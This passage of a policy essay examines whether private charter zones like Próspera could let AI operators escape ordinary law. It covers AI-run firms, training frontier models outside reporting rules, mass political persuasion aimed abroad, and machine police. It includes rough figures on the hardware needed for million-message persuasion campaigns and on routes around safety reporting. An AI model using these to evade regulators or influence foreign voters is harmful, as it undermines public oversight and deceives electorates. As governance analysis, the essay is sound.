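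Applying the tests only to an agent's own principal removes much of this difficulty. Before relying on a permission, the agent would ask whether its principal, or a company under the same control, had enough votes to pass the rule or block its repeal. If so, it would disregard the permission and apply the host state's ordinary law. The agent would only need to read a charter and a list of shareholders, not judge whether Dubai or Honduras is well governed. An agent working for Próspera's promoter would disregard the zone's permissions, while one working for an unrelated clinic there could rely on them.

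The limited test would still miss influence that stops short of control, such as a company paying a small country $100 million a year. It also does nothing about rulers who command their own agents. And if an AI developer writes the test, the developer decides what counts as law, and O'Keefe and colleagues did not want such a small and unrepresentative group choosing an agent's values. A legislature could write the test instead, for example by requiring every agent sold in the country to disregard permissions that the agent's principal controls.

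## What a zone would let AI operators do, and whom it would affect

Even if an AI system accepts a zone's rules as law, the fourth premise still has to hold: AI run from the zone could do what other law forbids, with effects large enough to weaken people's collective control. An operator gains nothing from permission to do what it could already do in Texas, and permission to train a giant model is worth little on an island without the electricity. Three questions help to pick out the uses that matter:

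- Do the main jurisdictions (here the United States, the EU and Britain) forbid the use today?
- Would it affect people outside the zone?
- Can the zone supply the chips, power and models it needs?

| Use | Do the main jurisdictions forbid it? | Effects outside the zone | Can a zone supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm run wholly by AI | Some company forms require a human director | Wherever it trades | Yes |
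| A frontier model without safety reporting | Yes, above certain sizes | Possibly severe | Not at the largest scale |
| Mass persuasion aimed abroad | In part, and the rules follow the audience | Nearly all of them | Yes |
| An automated security force | Mostly if armed, mostly not if unarmed | Neighbours and visitors | Yes, apart from weapons |
| Replacing nearly all human work in the zone | No | Small, except through trade | In part |

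### Firms without people

Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. Delaware requires human directors for corporations but not human managers for limited liability companies, which another company can manage. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) note that one of them argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several US states clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company. They now want Delaware to test the AIC, a company that an AI agent would run. One of them is the Delaware official who would run the test, and the other founded the firm building the AIC. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued in its own name, within a supervised trial.

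Other places offer something similar. The Cayman Islands have foundation companies, which need no shareholders, and Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2025* (2025) recommends them as a legal shell for an AI system. Argentina has proposed a company form for AI-run firms. But a handful of US states have bills to deny AI legal personhood, according to Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*.

A zone could drop the requirement for a human director. In Britain, a director who signs whatever the agents decide is still answerable for it, and a court can disqualify or fine that person. An operator that wanted nobody to answer for its firm would benefit from the change, but if Delaware adopts the AIC, the operator could get much the same thing there, with better courts and no doubt about whether the company legally exists.

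### Frontier models without reporting

The EU and California both regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, based partly on how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

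Training a model in a zone would not exempt a developer from the EU's AI Act if it then sold the model in Europe, because the Act also covers foreign companies that put models on the European market. Moving might help a developer that kept the model for its own use. The EU's duties mostly begin when a model goes on the market, so this developer would mainly be avoiding California's rules, and it would probably have to move its staff as well as its servers. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and most of them need customers in the places whose rules they would be trying to avoid.

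The power needed to train a model depends on its size. An Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, they would draw 14 megawatts, which is probably a large share of Roatán's present supply, but a promoter could build a plant of that size. Reaching California's threshold in the same time would take 140 megawatts, about 7% of Honduras's peak demand. The largest AI campuses now draw around a gigawatt, about half of that peak. Newer chips do more with the same power, but frontier developers use the gain to train larger models.

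A zone could therefore host a model large enough to trigger the European rules, but probably not one that competed with the best.

### Persuasion aimed abroad

Mass persuasion needs far less equipment. To send a million 500-word messages a day, each written for its recipient, an operator would have to generate nearly 8,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. One or two servers with eight chips each could do that using a mid-sized model that anyone can download. Almost all of the people affected would be outside the zone.

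The law on political messaging depends heavily on what the messages say and who pays for them. US federal law bars foreigners from spending money to influence elections, but a federal court held in 2011 that the ban does not cover advocacy on issues. California requires anyone who uses a bot to sway a vote to disclose that it is a bot. Since October 2025, the EU has required labels on political advertising, restricted the use of personal data to target it, and barred sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. In Britain, misleading people to interfere in politics on behalf of a foreign power is a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The definition of a foreign power includes an authority that administers part of a foreign country, so a promoter that governed a zone might expose its staff to a charge that employees of an ordinary company would not face.

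None of these rules depends on where the servers are, so a zone's legal code cannot lift them. But they can be hard to enforce when the people responsible are abroad. In 2018 the United States charged thirteen Russians with using fake accounts, run mainly from St Petersburg, to interfere in its 2016 election. None has stood trial, because Russia does not extradite its citizens. Honduras kept control of extradition when it created its zones, so Próspera could not promise anyone protection from it. But extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, and much political deception is probably not a crime in Honduras.

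A zone would also need other people's networks to deliver the messages. Email services and social media companies can block a sender without a court order, and they have experience doing so.

### Guards and workers

Companies in many countries already use unarmed patrol robots and camera systems that detect intruders. The rules are stricter for machines that can hurt people. In 1971 the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages for a trespasser wounded by a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse, reasoning that owners may not use a device to inflict force they could not legally use in person. US federal law also forbids flying an armed drone without permission.

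On Roatán, Honduran criminal law would apply to whoever deployed a machine that shot someone. But a zone can add public authority. The organic law told each ZEDE to set up its own police, and a promoter that helped run such a force could replace officers with machines that never refuse a lawful order. Ordinary American companies can hire guards but rarely get police powers. A machine police force would mostly affect residents, visitors and neighbours such as the villagers of Crawfish Rock. It might also make the zone harder to close, though it could not defeat a national army.

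No major jurisdiction forbids a firm to replace its workers. American law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and EU law requires them to consult workers' representatives first. Those rules cover dismissals, so they would not apply to a new firm that never hired anyone. A zone could become almost fully automated this way, at least in office work, but few people would lose their jobs. Próspera, for example, had 2,399 residents in March 2026, according to Erick Brimen. The wider effect would come through trade, if firms with no wage bill undersold competitors abroad. Importing countries could respond with tariffs or taxes, as they can with any cheap supplier.

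### Is a zone needed at all?

Most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear is already legal. A company can automate its offices in Ohio, run its agents through a Delaware company and lobby Congress with the profits. A zone would help little with most of the uses that the law does restrict, because the rules apply wherever the product is sold or the audience is, or because the zone lacks the electricity. On this view, anyone worried about gradual disempowerment should examine Delaware and California well before the zone on Roatán.

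The objection seems right about the present, but it assumes that the law stays as it is. If in 2030 a dozen large countries required a human with real authority at the head of every company, taxed automated work heavily and forbade AI agents to lobby, a zone without those rules would offer something scarce. The zone might also matter earlier, if companies could discourage governments from passing such laws by threatening to move there. Both replies depend on whether operators would move to a place for its law, and there is some evidence on that from other industries.

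### HavenCo

HavenCo was an earlier attempt to put computers beyond the reach of ordinary law. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs moved servers onto Sealand, a former sea fort that Roy Bates had declared a principality in the 1960s. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) tells the story in detail. HavenCo offered to host almost anything except spam, child pornography, hacking and laundering of drug money. Sean Hastings, one of its founders, had tried Anguilla first, but pornography and gambling were illegal there and a court could close a company down. The founders projected revenue of up to $65 million in the third year.

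HavenCo, which hosted servers on Sealand, got about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The company that carried its traffic over a cable to England went bankrupt, and the satellite link that replaced the cable was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Hosting on Sealand also cost roughly ten times as much as on land.

Grimmelmann's explanation for the lack of demand applies well to AI. A company that stored its email on Sealand to avoid a subpoena would still have offices and managers elsewhere, and a court there could order it to produce the email or hold its managers in contempt. Gambling sites had to set up companies in their customers' countries to take payments there, and then usually rented servers there too. Some customers found an ordinary country good enough. The Tibetan government in exile, one of HavenCo's few known clients, later used a host in Arkansas.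 Professional criminals didn't need to pay for a haven, since they could rent servers with stolen credit cards.

In its business plan, HavenCo judged that Sealand's rulers, the Bates family, were unlikely to breach their contract, because the company would control the fort once it moved in. In 2002 the family refused to host a film-streaming business that might have angered the United States, and later that year it took over HavenCo. Ryan Lackey, the founder who had stayed to run the servers, said that the family broke the takeover agreement within days and in effect nationalised the company. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this account. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much, because Sealand had no independent institution that could hold its rulers to a promise. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011), he adds that the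 company "still took law itself a bit too much for granted".

An AI operator could avoid some of these problems. HavenCo sold storage to others, while a promoter with its own AI agents would be its own customer. Those agents could also do a company's work as well as hold its files. Próspera has better connections than HavenCo's sea fort, and its promoter can invoke a treaty. But an AI-run firm would still need banks and payment services, which answer to regulators in larger countries.

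### Gene therapy on Roatán

Biotechnology is better evidence for the zones. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Minicircle, a gene-therapy company from Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site in Próspera in 2021, and that Unlimited Bio incorporated there later. Unlimited Bio's chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, says the zone's lax rules helped the company pursue a set of treatments for ageing. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reports that the zone's promoter agreed in July 2026 to work on life-science projects with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA.

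Few people have been involved so far. Tundra Space's *Evaluating the Safety and Efficacy of Injectable Klotho Plasmid Gene Therapy* lists a Minicircle trial with 24 volunteers and no placebo group. The trial has one site on Roatán and another in Austin, so the company could also run it outside the zone. It cannot sell the treatment in the US, however, because regulators there have not approved it. *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* (Flook, 2026) reports that Minicircle plans to offer it this year to people willing to travel to Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama. The Bahamas and Panama have no zone like Próspera, which suggests that a company can often find permissive rules without a private lawmaker.

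Gene therapy also suits a zone better than most AI services do. Patients fly to Roatán and are treated under the rules there, and the US drug regulator has little authority over an injection given in another country. An AI service usually has customers outside the zone, and the law where they live applies to it. The closest equivalent in AI would be work that stays inside the zone, such as developing a model that its owner never releases or letting agents run a company's internal affairs.

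### AI projects in zones by December 2026

Próspera has started to seek this kind of business. The Prosperity Press' *May in Próspera* (2026), the zone's newsletter, announced that Próspera was exploring an "AI agent sandbox" where agents could incorporate companies, pay taxes and gradually acquire more legal personality. Staff demonstrated access keys for agents at a town hall and asked for comments. A sales page, Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents*, describes the offer as "Legal personality, not personhood" and says company formation is the first service to open. The agent acts through a company formed in the zone and gets no rights of its own. The offer is more modest than the slogan suggests and resembles what a Cayman foundation company already provides.

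A customer would also be exposed to Próspera's legal troubles. In a disclaimer, Próspera (2025) warns of risks to the zone's registries, legal entities and contracts, and lists criminal prosecution among the possible consequences. An agent that needs a recognised company would be safer with one registered in Delaware, even if that company had a human manager.

Próspera's July 2026 agreement with the economy ministry covers data centres, but by early December there was no public sign that anyone had started building one.

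The Ciudad Blanca Tech Park, planned for Brus Laguna in La Mosquitia, is even vaguer, and its published description contains no plan for an AI facility. According to Política Argentina, New Land LLC promoted it with videos of a futuristic city of skyscrapers and offered investors residency linked to the capital they brought. Rolando Eude, president of a local indigenous council, says the project is not a ZEDE and is meant to develop the region. After the criticism began, the company took down part of the project's website.

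No zone elsewhere, including those proposed for Nevis and for US federal land, seems to be further along with a private AI code.

### Power, capital and customers

Companies that build data centres in Latin America seem to care more about electricity than about who writes the law. IDB Invest's *AI Factory* predicts that large AI campuses will gather where power, connectivity, land and the ability to carry out projects are all available. BNamericas' *Central America, a new frontier for datacenter expansion* names Panama and Costa Rica as the main hubs and Guatemala, El Salvador and the Dominican Republic as countries attracting new interest, but doesn't include Honduras in either group.

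Honduras's power supply is one likely reason. Energy for Growth Hub's *Honduras ESC Case Study* (2026) ranks the country among the worst in the Western Hemisphere for industrial access to electricity and describes the national utility as deeply in debt. La Prensa's *Congreso Nacional aprueba dos contratos de energía para mitigar el déficit eléctrico* (2026) reports that the Honduran Congress approved two emergency supply contracts in July 2026 because the country generates too little power. Diarra's *Honduras in Washington's Sights* (2026) reports that Thomas Hardy of the US Trade and Development Agency called energy reform the key to American investment in AI and data centres there.

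Ordinary states also attract data centres without exempting them from much of their law. *Trinidad and Tobago signs deals with U.S. companies for data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) describes agreements made despite the country's chronic water shortages. A data centre in Tocancipá, Colombia, operates in an ordinary free trade zone, according to *Latin America's Digital Infrastructure Revolution* (Clifford Chance, 2026).

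Investors do want some legal promises. In Paraguay, X8Cloud asked for a special electricity tariff for AI and contracts lasting 30 to 50 years, according to The Asunción Times' *AI Data Centre Paraguay Project Becomes Country's Biggest-Ever Foreign Investment*. Próspera's promoter says Honduras promised stability for about as long. But X8Cloud wanted a stable price for power and showed no interest in writing Paraguay's company law.

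Companies move their registration much more readily than their buildings. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* cites Tesla and SpaceX, which moved their legal homes from Delaware to Texas, and predicts that AI will give firms more freedom to relocate, because human staff tie a company to a city while AI workers can move between data centres. It also predicts that firms' choice of location will depend on computing capacity and cheap electricity as well as friendly regulation, so even a firm with no human staff might prefer Texas to Roatán.

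### Stricter laws and the threat to leave

If large countries restricted AI-run firms or automated work, some operators would have a stronger reason to move. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a typical sequence in which a government passes a rule for its own territory, companies decide whether to comply or move, and the government then decides whether to extend the rule to companies abroad. The paper finds that moving to evade regulation is fairly rare, even for digital firms, partly because companies expect governments to extend their rules.

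Companies can sometimes avoid one country's law by doing the restricted work in another. Google scanned books in the United States, where it successfully defended the practice as fair use, and offered the resulting search service in Europe without facing copyright liability there for the scanning. Training an AI model in a permissive zone and selling it elsewhere would follow the same plan. The AI Act already tries to prevent this for copyright by requiring anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting EU copyright, wherever the training took place. Congress did something similar in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails it stored in Europe. It passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data wherever they keep it.

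Lancieri and colleagues also describe how a company that relocates can share the gains with its new host country, which then has a reason to keep its rules loose. Their example is Ireland, with its low taxes and light regulation of technology companies. A zone would make such a deal easier, since the promoter could write the rules itself and pay the host country a share of the revenue.

A threat to leave can work even if no firm leaves. Suppose a country collects $2 billion a year in tax from AI firms and is considering a strict new law. If ministers see a 5% chance that the firms will leave, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If a working zone raises that estimate to 25%, the expected loss rises to $500 million a year, and a finance minister may start to object to the law.

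Such threats are common and have had mixed results. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill, giving other reasons, but signed the reporting law a year later, and the company stayed. Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on company registration, conceded more. In March 2025, after several well-known companies had left or considered leaving, it relaxed its rules on deals with controlling shareholders.

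Those companies threatened to go to Texas or Nevada, so companies can apply this kind of pressure without a zone. A zone could make the threat more credible if all the ordinary alternatives had adopted the same strict rules. Even then, the EU or the United States could require any company selling to its citizens to follow the rules, and few AI companies could do without either market. A country of five million people has a much smaller market to withhold, and might give in to a company that could point to a zone on a nearby island with a legal code already written.
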